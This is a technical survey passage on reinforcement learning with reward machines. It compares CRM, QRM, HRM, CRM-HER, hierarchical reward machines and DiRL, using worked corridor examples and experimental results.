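Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that CRM with tabular Q-learning converges to an optimal policy as long as the agent visits every state-action pair infinitely often. In a one-sentence proof, they observe that each copy still follows the transition probabilities of the pair it updates, so Watkins and Dayan's 1992 convergence proof for Q-learning applies directly.

The older proof uses the fact that the target, averaged over s′, equals the right-hand side of the Bellman optimality equation computed with the current table. If the largest error in the table is e, this average is off by at most γe. With γ below 1, repeated updates therefore shrink the errors, while a decreasing learning rate averages out the randomness in s′. This argument does not depend on which machine state the agent was in when it took the step. Bester and colleagues use the same argument for their counting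 automata.

The condition on visits is also easier to meet than in plain product learning. Each real step updates the entries for every machine state, so the agent only has to keep trying every action in every environment state, whatever state the machine is in. In the corridor, visits to cell 3 without coffee also count as visits with coffee.

However, the copies of a step are not independent, because CRM reuses the same environment data for every machine state without adding any. In the slippery corridor, the agent moved left from cell 2 thirty times without coffee and twenty times with it. CRM updates both entries 50 times, but with the same 50 outcomes, so an unlucky run of slips distorts both.

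The theorem is asymptotic, so it does not bound the number of steps the agent needs. The finite-sample guarantees for UCBVI-PRM, UCRL-RM and QR-Max do not cover CRM, and nobody seems to have published one that does. Those algorithms all explore using optimism, while CRM leaves exploration to the underlying learner, which often relies on occasional random actions. With a one-state machine, CRM is ordinary Q-learning, so any general bound for CRM would also have to hold for Q-learning with the same exploration rule. In some environments, random exploration takes exponentially many steps to find the reward.

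A method that reuses each step for every machine state can still learn more slowly than one that doesn't, as an experiment by Trapasso and colleagues shows. On a 10 × 10 grid, the agent had to collect a letter in the opposite corner, return to the start for coffee, and take both to an office in a third corner. R-Max, which shares nothing between machine states but explores systematically, needed about 50,000 steps on average to match an optimal policy. QRM, which reuses each step and in a table makes the same updates as CRM, needed about 162,000.

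### QRM and CRM

QRM (Q-learning for reward machines) is the older of the two methods. Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced it in 2018 together with reward machines. It keeps a separate Q-function q_u for each machine state u and uses every step (s, a, s′) to update all of them:

q_u(s, a) ← q_u(s, a) + α · [ δᵣ(u, σ) + γ · max q_u′(s′, a′) − q_u(s, a) ], where σ = L(s, a, s′) and u′ = δᵤ(u, σ)

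CRM has a single Q-function q(s, u, a). When the Q-values are stored in a table, the two methods are identical, because splitting CRM's table into one table per machine state doesn't change any update.

QRM and CRM differ once neural networks replace the table, because QRM trains one network per machine state and CRM trains a single network for all of them. The machine states share weights in the single network, so an update for one also changes the estimates for the others. This can help if the stages of a task have something in common, such as walls to avoid, but it can also overwrite what the network has learned about another stage.

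In the experiment with coloured balls, CRM's single network had about 2.1 million weights between its hidden layers, and each of QRM's separate networks had about 20,000. QRM would need about a hundred machine states for its networks to match that total. Deep Q-learning stores past steps in a replay buffer and trains on random batches from it, so a programmer can add CRM by storing the copies there too. Toro Icarte and colleagues made both the buffer and the batches |U| times as large for CRM, so that the buffer covered as many real steps as it would have without CRM.

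The convergence theorem does not extend to either method with neural networks, since deep Q-learning itself has no such guarantee.

### When the copies help

A copy can earn a reward only if the real step would have earned one in some machine state. CRM therefore helps most when the agent, while working on one stage of the task, happens to do what another stage requires. According to Toro Icarte and colleagues, CRM makes rewards less sparse, meaning that the agent encounters them less rarely, if the copies raise the probability that at least one machine state receives a positive reward.

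The corridor meets this condition. An agent that chooses its direction by a coin toss takes 28 steps on average to deliver the coffee, and plain product learning has no reward to learn from until then. CRM has a reward to learn from once the agent first reaches the office, with or without coffee, which takes 12 steps on average.

Suppose we keep the same machine and change only the layout, so that the agent starts in cell 0 and the coffee is in cell 2. The agent can no longer reach the office without passing the coffee, so its first visit to the office is also its first delivery. With the same coin-tossing policy, the first reward comes after 16 steps on average for both methods.

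Toro Icarte and colleagues designed two tasks for a simulated running robot, HalfCheetah, that show the same contrast. In the first, the robot earns a reward of 1,000 for each lap between two points, A and B. A robot trying to reach B sometimes ends up at A, and the program can use those steps to learn to get to A. CRM did far better than plain product learning on this task.

In the second task, the robot has to run past points B, C, D and E to F, where it receives its only large reward. The machine is a chain that advances at each point. A copy in the last machine state would earn the reward when the robot reached F. But the robot has to pass all the other points on the way, so the real machine is also in its last state by then, and the copies don't earn the first reward any sooner. CRM still helped a little, but its results were unreliable.

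A designer can check the condition before training by asking whether the agent could plausibly trigger the label for a late stage while it is still in an early one. The answer is usually yes for tasks with unordered subtasks, loops, or targets spread around the starting point. It is usually no for a sequence of targets along a single route, or for a task whose last stage is behind a door that only the earlier stages can open. Until the door opens, the agent has no experience of the environment states behind it, and copies can't supply any because they change only the machine state.

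### Why the learner must be off-policy

The agent chose the action in each copied step based on its actual automaton state u, not the copy's state ū. For example, an agent without coffee heads for the coffee machine, so copying its steps to u₁ produces data in which an agent with coffee walks away from the office. An on-policy method learns the value of the policy that produced the data, so it would treat these steps as examples of how the agent behaves with coffee.

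Reusing steps this way can give wrong targets in SARSA, an on-policy relative of Q-learning, because its target uses the next action the agent actually takes instead of the best one. Suppose the values in the corridor are already optimal, and an agent without coffee moves right from cell 2 to cell 3 and then turns left. In the copy for u₁, the target for the first move should be 0.9, since an agent with coffee would continue to the office. SARSA would instead use the value of turning left in (3, u₁), which is 0.81, so its target would be 0.9 · 0.81 ≈ 0.73. Q-learning uses the maximum value over the actions in (3, u₁), so its target is 0.9 whatever the agent did next.

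One can repair SARSA by drawing a new next action for each copy from the policy for (s′, ū′). Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, are harder to repair because they need actions to occur as often as the current policy would choose them. The usual correction multiplies each sample by the probability ratio π(a | s, ū) / π(a | s, u). If the agent moves right from cell 2 with probability 0.05 without coffee and 0.95 with it, a right move made without coffee gets a weight of 19 in the copy with coffee. The weights multiply over a sequence of steps, so three such moves in a row would have a weight of 6,859. The estimate then depends on a few rare samples and becomes very noisy. The method would also have to correct for the agent visiting some cells more often with coffee than without.

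Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore use CRM only with off-policy learners: tabular Q-learning, deep Q-learning, and DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient). DDPG handles continuous actions, such as the force on a joint. Although it has "policy gradient" in its name, it can learn off-policy because one network estimates Q-values from stored steps, as in deep Q-learning, and a second network learns to output the action with the highest estimated Q-value.

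### Combining CRM with hindsight experience replay

CRM cannot produce a reward if no real step would have earned one in any machine state. Hindsight experience replay (HER), which Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017, deals with this by changing the goal. If the agent was supposed to reach one point and ended up at another, HER stores the run a second time with the point it reached as the goal, so that the second version counts as a success. A neural network that receives the goal as an input can learn from such runs how to reach nearby goals, including the original one.

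CRM and HER both relabel experience, but they change different things. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that reward machines can express tasks that HER cannot, such as reaching a goal while avoiding certain objects, or repeating a loop. HER can produce a policy that works for unseen goals, but it is unclear how to get the same from CRM for new machines. They suggested studying the two methods together, which Olivieri and colleagues did in *Do It for HER*.

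HER needs a definition of a goal, which an automaton does not directly provide. Olivieri and colleagues use a pair (s, q), where q is an automaton state one transition away from acceptance and s is an environment state that triggers that transition. The combined method, CRM-HER, then processes each run in two stages:

1. It copies the run once for each automaton state, as in CRM, and recomputes the rewards.
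2. It applies HER to the real run and to every copy, with the last pair in each version as the new goal.

The researchers say this adds 2|Q| artificial versions of each run to the replay buffer, where |Q| is the number of automaton states. The first stage lets the agent practice parts of the task it has not yet reached, and the second ensures that some versions end in success.

Olivieri and colleagues tested the method in two simulated environments with continuous states and actions. In Parking, the agent controls the throttle and steering of a car in an empty car park and observes the car's position, velocity and orientation. In Reacher, it controls the two joints of a robotic arm. The table's counts of non-terminal automaton states follow from the task descriptions.

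| Environment | Task | Tolerance at the final goal | Non-terminal states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | Pass checkpoint A, then reach a position | 0.03 | 2 |
| Parking | Pass A and B in either order, then reach a position | 0.03 | 4 |
| Parking | Pass A, then park in a given spot at the right angle | 0.0144 (weighted sum of errors) | 2 |
| Parking | Pass A and B in either order, then park as above | 0.0144 (weighted sum of errors) | 4 |
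| Reacher | Move the hand to the far left, then to a point | 0.01 | 2 |
| Reacher | Move the hand to the far left, then to the base, then to a point | 0.01 | 3 |
| Reacher | The same, with a smaller target | 0.005 | 3 |

Olivieri and colleagues compared plain DDPG on the product, DDPG with CRM, DDPG with HER, and DDPG with CRM-HER, with 20 runs each. The networks had two hidden layers of 400 and 300 units, and the discount factor was 0.99. An episode lasted at most 200 steps, or 300 in the hardest parking task, and counted as a success if the agent reached the goal in that time. They plot the success rates as learning curves and discuss them in the text, but do not tabulate the final values.

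In the two parking tasks that only required reaching a position, CRM alone performed about as well as the best method, including in the one with four automaton states. When the car also had to park at the right angle after one checkpoint, CRM fell behind the methods that used HER. This fits the condition for useful copies, because a car that is still looking for its checkpoint is very unlikely to park correctly by accident. Plain DDPG struggled in most tasks and failed completely in both tasks that required correct parking.

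CRM-HER was the best method or close to it in all four parking tasks. In the hardest one, with two checkpoints and exact parking, Olivieri and colleagues report that no other method learned a successful policy. They also cite this task as one where HER alone performed well, which is hard to reconcile with that result. This was also the only task for which they changed a training setting other than episode length. They raised the batch size from 256 to 1,024 because the algorithms did not otherwise learn a meaningful policy. CRM-HER's advantage on this task may therefore depend on the batch size.

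CRM-HER does not seem to have had the advantage of extra memory in the comparison. The published settings list a buffer of one million steps for every task, with no larger value for the methods that store copies. The automaton for the hardest task has five states, including the accepting one, so CRM-HER stores about ten artificial versions of each run. If all methods used the same buffer size, the buffer held about 100,000 real steps for CRM-HER and a million for plain DDPG.

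The results were less clear on Reacher, where no method was consistently best in success rate or total reward. CRM-HER learned faster in the first two tasks, but Olivieri and colleagues do not report faster learning in the third, which has a quarter of the target area of the second. CRM-HER had a more consistent advantage in cumulative regret, which they measured against an ideal policy that always succeeds.

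## Splitting the task into sub-policies

CRM shares experience between the stages of a task, but it still learns a single policy, and the reward for that policy may come only at the end. HRM (hierarchical reinforcement learning for reward machines) instead gives each transition of the machine its own small policy and reward. A high-level policy then chooses which transition to attempt next. Toro Icarte and colleagues, who introduced HRM together with CRM, had used a similar method with hand-picked sub-policies as a baseline in their 2018 paper, whereas HRM derives the sub-policies from the machine. Agents often learn faster with HRM, but they can end up with a worse policy than plain product learning would eventually find.

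### One option per transition

An option is a sub-policy that controls the agent for several steps. It specifies the states in which the agent may start it, the policy that chooses actions while it runs, and the probability that it stops in each state.

HRM creates an option for every pair of machine states (u, v) such that some label takes the machine from u to v. This includes self-loops, where v is the same as u. The machine for fetching coffee and mail in either order and taking them to the office gives nine options:

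| Machine state | Options that change the state | Self-loop |
|---|---|---|
| u₀ (neither item) | get coffee (to u₁), get mail (to u₂) | stay in u₀ |
| u₁ (only coffee) | get mail (to u₃) | stay in u₁ |
| u₂ (only mail) | get coffee (to u₃) | stay in u₂ |
| u₃ (both) | go to the office (to t) | stay in u₃ |

A designer can often remove some of these options. Toro Icarte and colleagues leave out the self-loops in their experiments because no optimal policy in their environments needs them, which reduces the nine options to five. They also leave out options that lead to a bad terminal state, such as breaking a decoration. A self-loop is worth keeping if waiting can be the best choice, for example when every way out of a state carries a penalty.

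The agent can start the option from u to v in any environment state, as long as the machine is in u. The option stops when the episode ends or when the machine leaves u, even if it moves to a state other than v. Since the machine stays in u while the option runs, the option's policy needs only the environment state s as input.

If an agent heading for the coffee steps on the mail, the machine moves to u₂ and the option stops before reaching its target. The coffee option therefore learns to avoid the mail. This need not put the agent at a disadvantage, because the high-level policy can choose the mail first if it lies on the way.

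### How the options learn

Each option learns to bring about its transition as soon as possible. On every step, its training reward is the machine's ordinary reward in state u plus one of the following:

- a bonus r⁺ if the machine moves from u to v
- a penalty r⁻ if the machine moves to any other new state
- nothing if the machine stays in u

Self-loop options receive only the ordinary reward.

Toro Icarte and colleagues describe this rule in words, but their printed formula differs slightly because it also adds r⁻ on every step where the machine stays in u. Suppose r⁺ = 1, r⁻ = −1, γ = 0.9 and the ordinary reward is 0. The target transition is ten steps away and a wrong one is one step away. Under the rule as described, reaching the target is worth 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39 and the wrong transition is worth −1. Under the printed formula, the nine penalties on the way reduce the value of reaching the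 target to about −5.74, so the option would learn to trigger the wrong transition. The two rules agree when r⁻ = 0, the value the researchers used in their grid experiments.

All options learn from every step, through the same kind of counterfactual update as in CRM. For each option from ū to v, the program looks up what the label would have done in ū and moves one entry of that option's table towards this target:

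training reward + γ · max q_ū,v(s′, a′)

If the label would have taken the machine out of ū, or if s′ is terminal, the target is the training reward alone, so the values of later stages never enter an option's table. This keeps each learning problem short, but each option is learned without regard to what the agent has to do next.

### Choosing among the options

The high-level policy uses a table q(s, u, v) to choose among the options that start in the current machine state u. Because the values also depend on the environment state s, the agent can learn to start with the coffee or the mail, whichever is closer.

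The program updates this table when an option stops. Suppose the option started in (s, u), ran for k steps with machine rewards r₁ to r_k, and ended in (s′, u′). The target for q(s, u, v) is then:

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹r_k + γᵏ · max q(s′, u′, v′)

The maximum runs over the options available in u′, and the last term disappears if the episode has ended. The bonus and penalty don't appear here, so the high-level policy learns from the task's real reward.

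The published pseudocode for HRM seems to contain two slips. When it checks whether an option would have stopped, it compares the next machine state with the agent's actual state u instead of the option's start state ū. It also doesn't store the environment state in which the option started, so it updates the entry for the state just before the option's last step.

### Why learning is faster

With HRM, the agent can start learning as soon as any transition of the machine becomes possible. In the first corridor, reaching either end produces a bonus for one of the options, so the coin-tossing agent gets its first reward to learn from after four steps on average, compared with 12 for CRM and 28 for plain product learning.

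HRM also helps when the coffee lies on the way to the office, a layout in which CRM does not bring the reward any sooner. The coffee option receives its first bonus after four steps on average instead of 16.

Each option is also shorter than the whole task. In the best run of the original corridor, the office option covers four steps and the coffee option two, and they learn in parallel. The high-level policy makes only two decisions per run, so the real reward first affects its entry for the start state in the second episode, rather than in the sixth as in plain product learning.

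These gains require more computing time and memory. After each step, CRM makes one update per machine state and HRM makes one per option. If the task is to reach ten items in any order, the machine has 1,023 non-terminal states but 5,120 transitions between different states, so HRM makes about five times as many updates as CRM, even without counting self-loops. Much of this work is redundant because, for each item, 512 options serve the same purpose of reaching it.

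### Two coffee machines

HRM can settle on a bad policy even with tabular learning and unlimited training, as in the following corridor. It has ten cells, numbered 0 to 9. The agent starts in cell 2, coffee is available in cells 0 and 5, and the office is cell 9. As before, the agent earns 1 for reaching the office with coffee, and γ = 0.9. The table compares the two ways of doing the task, with r⁺ = 1.

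| | Coffee in cell 0 | Coffee in cell 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to the coffee | 2 | 3 |
| Value to the coffee option | γ = 0.90 | γ² = 0.81 |
| Steps from the coffee to the office | 9 | 4 |
| Total steps | 11 | 7 |
| Discounted return for the task | γ¹⁰ ≈ 0.349 | γ⁶ ≈ 0.531 |

The coffee option's optimal policy is to go left, because it reaches its bonus sooner that way. The agent then has to walk the whole length of the corridor, and its return is about a third lower than it could have been. A larger bonus would not help, because it would scale the option's values for both directions by the same factor.

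The high-level policy cannot correct the mistake. Both coffees produce the label {coffee}, which takes the machine from u₀ to u₁, so a single option covers both. The high-level policy learns the true value of that option in cell 2, which is 0.349, but the only alternative is the self-loop in u₀. No reward is available in u₀, so all actions are equally good for the self-loop option, and it does not learn to go to cell 5.

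CRM and plain product learning avoid this problem because their target for picking up coffee includes the value of the pair where the agent ends up. That value is 0.729 for (5, u₁) and 0.430 for (0, u₁), a difference that more than makes up for the extra step.

If coffee were available in only one cell, the agent would always finish the first stage there, so the best it could do would be to reach that cell as quickly as possible. More generally, HRM can still find an optimal policy if movement is deterministic, each transition of the machine can happen in only one environment state, and the only reward comes at the end of the task.

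### Repairs and their cost

To give each coffee its own option in HRM as published, the designer must give the coffees separate labels that lead to different machine states, because HRM has one option per pair of machine states. This increases the number of non-terminal states from two to three (no coffee, coffee from the left, coffee from the right) and the number of useful options from two to four. The high-level policy can then compare 0.349 with 0.531 and choose the coffee in cell 5.

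Minimising the automaton would merge the two coffee states again and undo the repair, so the designer has to skip that step.

The number of extra states depends on how many places the agent has to choose between. For a single coffee task with k coffee machines, the automaton has k + 1 non-terminal states. If the coffee-and-mail task has two places for each item, the number of non-terminal states grows from four to at least seven, and the number of useful options grows from five to 14. A coffee counter 20 cells long would need 21 non-terminal states if every cell mattered.

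Another fix is to create an option for each label instead of each pair of machine states. The two coffee labels could then trigger the same transition but have separate options, so the product would not grow. The high-level policy would still have more options to choose from, and the designer would still have to know which places to distinguish.

The designer could also replace the fixed bonus with the estimated value of the pair in which the option ends. The coffee option would then favor cell 5, but its values would depend on the later stages, which would bring back the long learning problem that HRM is meant to avoid.

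Separate labels for places don't help when something other than place matters, such as speed. In a task where the HalfCheetah robot runs back and forth between A and B, Toro Icarte and colleagues found that HRM learned to run at full speed until the robot reached its target, so the robot kept going for a few steps before it could turn round. CRM learned to slow down before arriving. To fix this with labels, the designer would have to label slow and fast arrivals differently and choose a suitable speed in advance.

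### Machines that call other machines

HRM has two levels, one for choosing transitions and one for choosing actions. In *Hierarchies of Reward Machines*, Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues (2022) allow any number of levels by letting one machine call another, like functions in a computer program. They also abbreviate this different formalism to HRM.

In one of their tasks, the agent makes a book on a grid. It has to make paper and leather in either order and then visit one more location. Making paper and making leather each take two events in a fixed order, and each has its own small machine. The main machine calls these machines as follows:

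1. Each transition of the main machine names a machine to call and a condition, which the researchers call a context.
2. The call starts when a label satisfies the context and also triggers the first transition of the called machine. The program then stores the main machine's next state on a stack.
3. The called machine reads the labels that follow until it reaches an accepting state.
4. The program removes the top entry from the stack, and the main machine continues from the stored state.

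An ordinary transition is a call to a special machine that accepts immediately. Contexts prevent ambiguity about which machine to call. For example, if one label could start both the paper machine and the leather machine, a context such as "not the first leather event" rules out one of the calls. The context applies only to the first step of the call.

A machine may not call itself, directly or through other machines. The stack therefore has a maximum depth, and every hierarchy has an equivalent flat machine, meaning one without calls. The pushdown reward machines of Varricchione and colleagues have no such limit on stack depth.

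Furelos-Blanco and colleagues prove that the flat machine can be exponentially larger than the hierarchy, using a family of hierarchies with h levels. The lowest machine waits for event a and then event b. Every other machine calls the one below it twice in a row. Each machine has three states, so the hierarchy has 3h states. Flattening replaces each call with a copy of the called machine, which roughly doubles the size at every level and gives 2ʰ + 1 states. With ten levels, the hierarchy has 30 states and the flat machine has 1,025.

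A hierarchy can have fewer states than the equivalent flat machine only because it reuses machines. If each machine had two states and called the one below it only once, a hierarchy of h machines would have 2h states and the flat machine would have two.

A hierarchy shortens the description of the task but doesn't reduce the amount of progress to track. In the ten-level example, the agent still has to trigger 1,024 events, and the stack records how far it has got. A policy that depended on the whole stack would face about as many product states as with the flat machine. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues avoid this by giving each called machine a policy that ignores which machine called it, so the agent can use the same policy for making paper wherever a task requires paper.

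The result is recursively optimal, meaning that each sub-policy is optimal for its own subtask. This does not solve the two-coffee problem, because if fetching coffee were a called machine, its policy could not depend on where the caller will send the agent next.

Unlike HRM, their method represents the condition on each transition as a list of alternatives and creates one option per alternative. A designer can therefore get two options without adding a machine state by labelling the two coffees separately and writing the transition as "left coffee or right coffee". The method also keeps one Q-function per condition, so options that wait for the same event share what they learn. This sharing removes most of the redundancy in the example with ten unordered items.

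The upper levels learn from whole calls, and only from those that succeeded. This makes training more stable, because the upper levels don't have to adjust to the early failures of the lower ones. But the estimated value of a call then doesn't reflect how often it fails.

### Experiments with hierarchies

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues compared hand-written hierarchies with the smallest equivalent flat machines, averaging five runs. The agent moved around a 13 × 13 grid with four rooms, each containing a lava cell that ended the episode. They trained the flat machines with their own option method and with CRM. The hierarchy and the flat machine with options learned at a similar rate on a two-level task, but the hierarchy learned faster on a three-level and a four-level task. The two option methods used the same policies for reaching individual events, so the researchers attribute the difference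 to the hierarchy's calls. CRM was slower, which they attribute to sparser rewards.

The advantage was smaller when the grid had no lava or when the agent could easily find the reward. Without lava, the agent can still finish the task after a poor choice of option.

Hierarchies made a larger difference when the program had to learn the machine itself from the agent's experience. For the two-level task, learning the hierarchy took 1.5 seconds on average. Learning a flat machine took 3.2 seconds with the same program and between 17 and 348 seconds with three others. For the larger tasks, the program learned each hierarchy in a few minutes at most, while none of the programs learned a useful flat machine within the two-hour limit. *FORM* (2025), a later paper on learning machines, reports that learning still quickly becomes infeasible as the number of states, alternatives or observable events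 grows.

Part of the gain came from exploration. On the two-level task in the grid with lava, an agent that used only single actions needed 128 times as many episodes to collect its first successful runs as one that could use policies from simpler tasks. The method requires a suitable set of tasks, and the program must know each task's level in advance because it learns the lower levels first. A larger library of machines also slows learning, because the program has more possible calls to consider. Learning was five to seven times as fast on the grids when the researchers offered only the machines that a task needed.

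### Planning over the task graph

In all the methods so far, the agent learns by trial and error which subtask to attempt next. DiRL, introduced by Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2021) in *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications*, uses a planning algorithm to choose instead. It aims to maximize the probability of completing the task rather than the discounted reward.

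The designer writes the task in a small language that can require the agent to reach a region, stay safe on the way, do one subtask after another, or do one of two subtasks. A program turns this specification into a directed graph. Each vertex represents a region of the environment, and each edge represents the subtask of getting from one region to the next. The number of vertices grows in proportion to the length of the specification. The graph has no cycles, so it cannot express an endless patrol. If the agent may do subtasks in any order, the designer has to write the possible orders as alternatives.

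Each edge gets its own policy and a weight of −log P, where P is the probability that the policy completes the subtask. Adding these weights corresponds to multiplying the probabilities, so the path with the lowest total weight is the one most likely to succeed.

DiRL finds this path with a version of Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm. Starting with the initial vertex, it repeats these steps:

1. Pick the unprocessed vertex with the cheapest known path from the start. If it is a final vertex, return the policies along that path.
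2. Run the policies along that path to find out in which states the agent arrives.
3. Train a policy for each edge that leaves the vertex, using those arrival states as starting states.
4. Estimate the success probability of each new policy and use it as the cost of the edge.

In an example from the paper, the agent has to visit either the top-left or the bottom-right room and then the top-right room. Suppose it reaches the top-left room with probability 0.8 and continues to the top-right room with probability 0.9. It reaches the bottom-right room with probability 0.95, but continues from there with probability only 0.1 because there is no direct route. DiRL processes the bottom-right room first because it is easier to reach, with a cost of 0.05, but the full path through it has a cost of 2.35. The path through the top-left room has a cost of only 0.33, so DiRL returns that path. It succeeds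 with probability 0.8 · 0.9 = 0.72, compared with 0.095 for the other.

Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that the agent completes the task with a probability of at least e^(−c), where c is the cost of the path. The probability can be higher, because the agent may happen to satisfy the specification in some other way. DiRL is not guaranteed to find the best path, because Dijkstra's algorithm requires fixed costs, and here the cost of an edge depends on where in the region the agent arrives.

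The two-coffee problem can therefore occur here too. Suppose the agent's battery lasts eight steps, and the specification treats both coffees as one region. The agent can reach either coffee in time, so training the first policy does not favor cell 5. But if the agent goes to cell 0, it cannot reach the office before the battery runs out. Making each coffee its own region adds one vertex to the graph and solves the problem, because DiRL then finds that the path through cell 0 always fails.

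Jothimurugan and colleagues tested DiRL on a map of 16 rooms with continuous movement, using five specifications with one to five segments. In each segment, the agent had to visit one of two rooms and then a third. DiRL learned good policies for all five specifications, and the number of steps it needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of edges. None of the other methods, which included QRM and HRM, got beyond the second specification. The researchers suggest that QRM and HRM failed because they don't plan at the high level.

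However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of planning, because DiRL also assumes that training can restart from any state the agent has already visited. This is possible in a simulator but usually not on a physical robot. Without restarts, the agent would have to follow its earlier policies to each region before practising the next subtask, and those steps would add to the total. Restarting probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since a baseline that could also start from any region and plan over the graph failed on the longer specifications. Jothimurugan and colleagues attribute that failure to the baseline training each edge policy several times, whereas DiRL trains each one at most once.

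DiRL also chooses one path before the agent starts. If the agent can get the coffee and the mail in either order, DiRL uses the same order in every run, even if the agent sometimes starts next to the coffee and sometimes next to the mail. HRM can choose a different order in each case because its high-level policy depends on the environment state.

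## What the experiments measured

Toro Icarte and colleagues published the broadest comparison of plain product learning, CRM and HRM in the 2022 journal version of their paper. CRM and HRM both did better than plain product learning in every experiment, and CRM reached the best final policy in all but one. Later experiments by other groups mostly agree, but also show how much the result depends on the task and on the way the agent explores.

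### The 2022 comparison

The researchers used four environments:

| Environment | Tasks | Underlying learner | Runs per setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office grid | 4 | Tabular Q-learning | 60 |
| Crafting grid | 10 | Tabular Q-learning | 60 (6 on each of 10 random maps) |
| Water world (the box of moving coloured balls) | 10 | Double deep Q-learning | 20 (2 on each of 10 random maps) |
| HalfCheetah (the running robot) | 2 | DDPG | 20 |

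Double deep Q-learning uses one neural network to pick the best next action and another to estimate its value, which makes it less prone than deep Q-learning to overestimating action values.

In the first three environments, the researchers trained some agents on all the tasks together and others on a single task. The HalfCheetah agents always trained on one task.

The experiments measured the average reward per step. On the office grid, the researchers scaled it so that an optimal policy scores 1. In water world, they divided by the best run's score instead, so a policy that scores 1 there may not be optimal.

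### Results on the grids

The four office tasks were to deliver coffee, deliver mail, deliver both, and patrol four marked locations, all without breaking a decoration. The agent switched to the next task after every episode. CRM quickly learned to do all four tasks optimally and far outperformed plain product learning. HRM learned faster than CRM at first but converged to worse policies, because it trains each option without accounting for what comes after it.

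The researchers then trained new agents only on delivering both coffee and mail. CRM still did best, but its lead over plain product learning was smaller.

The single-task result is a better guide for a designer who has only one task. With four tasks, a plain learner spends a quarter of its episodes on each and learns only about that task from those episodes. CRM and HRM use every step to learn all four tasks, so part of their larger lead comes from sharing experience between tasks rather than between the stages of one task.

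In the crafting grid, which Andreas and colleagues introduced in 2017, the agent collects raw materials and turns them into objects. To make a bridge, for example, it must get iron and wood and then use the factory. The original tasks fixed the order of all steps. Toro Icarte and colleagues removed the unnecessary orderings, so the agent could get iron or wood first. The hardest task, getting a gem, has five steps and needs seven non-terminal machine states.

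The methods ranked in the same order as in the office, but the gap was much larger. The researchers describe Q-learning alone as hopeless here, because the task is more complex and the agent finds the reward less often.

### Results with neural networks

The water world tasks range from touching two balls in sequence to completing three such pairs in any order. CRM did best when the agents trained on all ten tasks, and HRM again learned faster at first and then fell behind. The single-task experiment used a stricter task, in which the agent had to touch a red, then a green, then a blue ball and failed if it touched any ball out of turn. CRM ended with better policies here too.

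The results on HalfCheetah depended more on the task. In the first task, the agent ran back and forth between two points in episodes of 1,000 steps. By the end of training, CRM completed about nine laps per episode and HRM about six.

On this task, the choice of method determined whether the agent learned anything, not just how quickly. Plain product learning ran for 30 million steps, which took more than three days, and its policy was still no better than random.

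The second task was designed to suit HRM. Its machine is a chain of six states, including the terminal one. HRM reached the goal in under 90 steps. CRM reached it in 120 steps in some runs, but it was unreliable.

### Shaping the reward with the automaton

The comparison also tested automated reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards computed from the machine. It relies on a result that Ng and colleagues proved in 1999. A potential function Φ assigns a number to each state, and adding γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward of every step does not change which policies are optimal.

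To get the potentials, the program treats the machine as a small decision process in which the agent can choose any label at any time. It computes the value v(u) of each machine state u by value iteration, which applies the Bellman equation repeatedly until the values stop changing. The potential of u is −v(u), and terminal states have potential 0.

For the coffee task with γ = 0.9, v(u₁) is 1, because one label is enough to earn the reward. The value v(u₀) is 0.9, because it takes two. The office version of the machine, with decorations, gives these rewards:

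| Event | Ordinary reward | Added reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens in u₀ | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| The agent gets coffee | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing happens in u₁ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| The agent delivers the coffee | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| The agent breaks a decoration in u₀ | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The agent breaks a decoration in u₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The added rewards have the same discounted total of 0.9 whatever the agent does, so they don't change the ranking of policies, even though they reward the agent for waiting or breaking a decoration. An agent that waits in u₀ forever receives 0.09 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.9 in added reward, and one that breaks a decoration on its first step also receives 0.9. On the best run in the first corridor, the added rewards raise the total return by the same 0.9, from 0.590 to 1.490. The designer cannot remove the reward for breaking decorations by giving bad endings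 a different potential, because the theorem requires the same potential for all terminal states.

Shaping helped plain product learning and CRM on both grids. It did not help in the continuous environments, and in water world it made every method worse when the agents trained on all ten tasks.

Shaping may have improved learning on the grids by effectively lowering the initial Q-values. Wiewiora proved in 2003, in a result that *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* also cites, that adding shaping with potential Φ to tabular Q-learning has the same effect on behaviour as adding Φ to each initial Q-value. Toro Icarte and colleagues started all values at 2 so that the agent would try every action at least a few times. No policy can earn more than 1 in a delivery task, so these values are far too high and take many updates to correct. In the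 coffee task, shaping is equivalent to starting at 1.1 in u₀ and 1.0 in u₁. A designer might therefore get the same improvement by choosing lower initial values and leaving the reward unchanged.

Shaping made HRM worse under most settings, and the researchers were not certain why. One possible cause is that an option ends before the added rewards have balanced out. Suppose the coffee option receives the added rewards as well as its bonus of 1, and can reach the coffee in ten steps. Without shaping, getting coffee has a value of 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 and never getting it has a value of 0. With shaping, the values are about 0.935 and 0.9. The advantage of getting coffee shrinks to a tenth of what it was, which makes the behavior harder to learn. The theorem does not prevent this, because it assumes a potential of 0 where the learning problem ends, and the coffee option ends in u₁, which has a potential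 of −1.

### Computing time

CRM and HRM need fewer environment steps than plain product learning but do more work after each one. Toro Icarte and colleagues report these average running times, without shaping:

| Environment | Setting | Plain product | CRM | HRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office grid (seconds) | One task | 2.5 | 11.9 | 16.1 |
| Office grid (seconds) | Four tasks | 2.9 | 32.1 | 38.6 |
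| Crafting grid (minutes) | One task | 0.9 | 6.3 | 8.8 |
| Crafting grid (minutes) | Ten tasks | 1.3 | 49.2 | 62.4 |
| Water world (hours) | One task | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Water world (hours) | Ten tasks | 3.1 | 23.4 | 37.1 |
| HalfCheetah (hours) | Back and forth | 7.7 | 6.4 | 5.2 |
| HalfCheetah (hours) | Chain | 7.1 | 7.4 | 5.7 |

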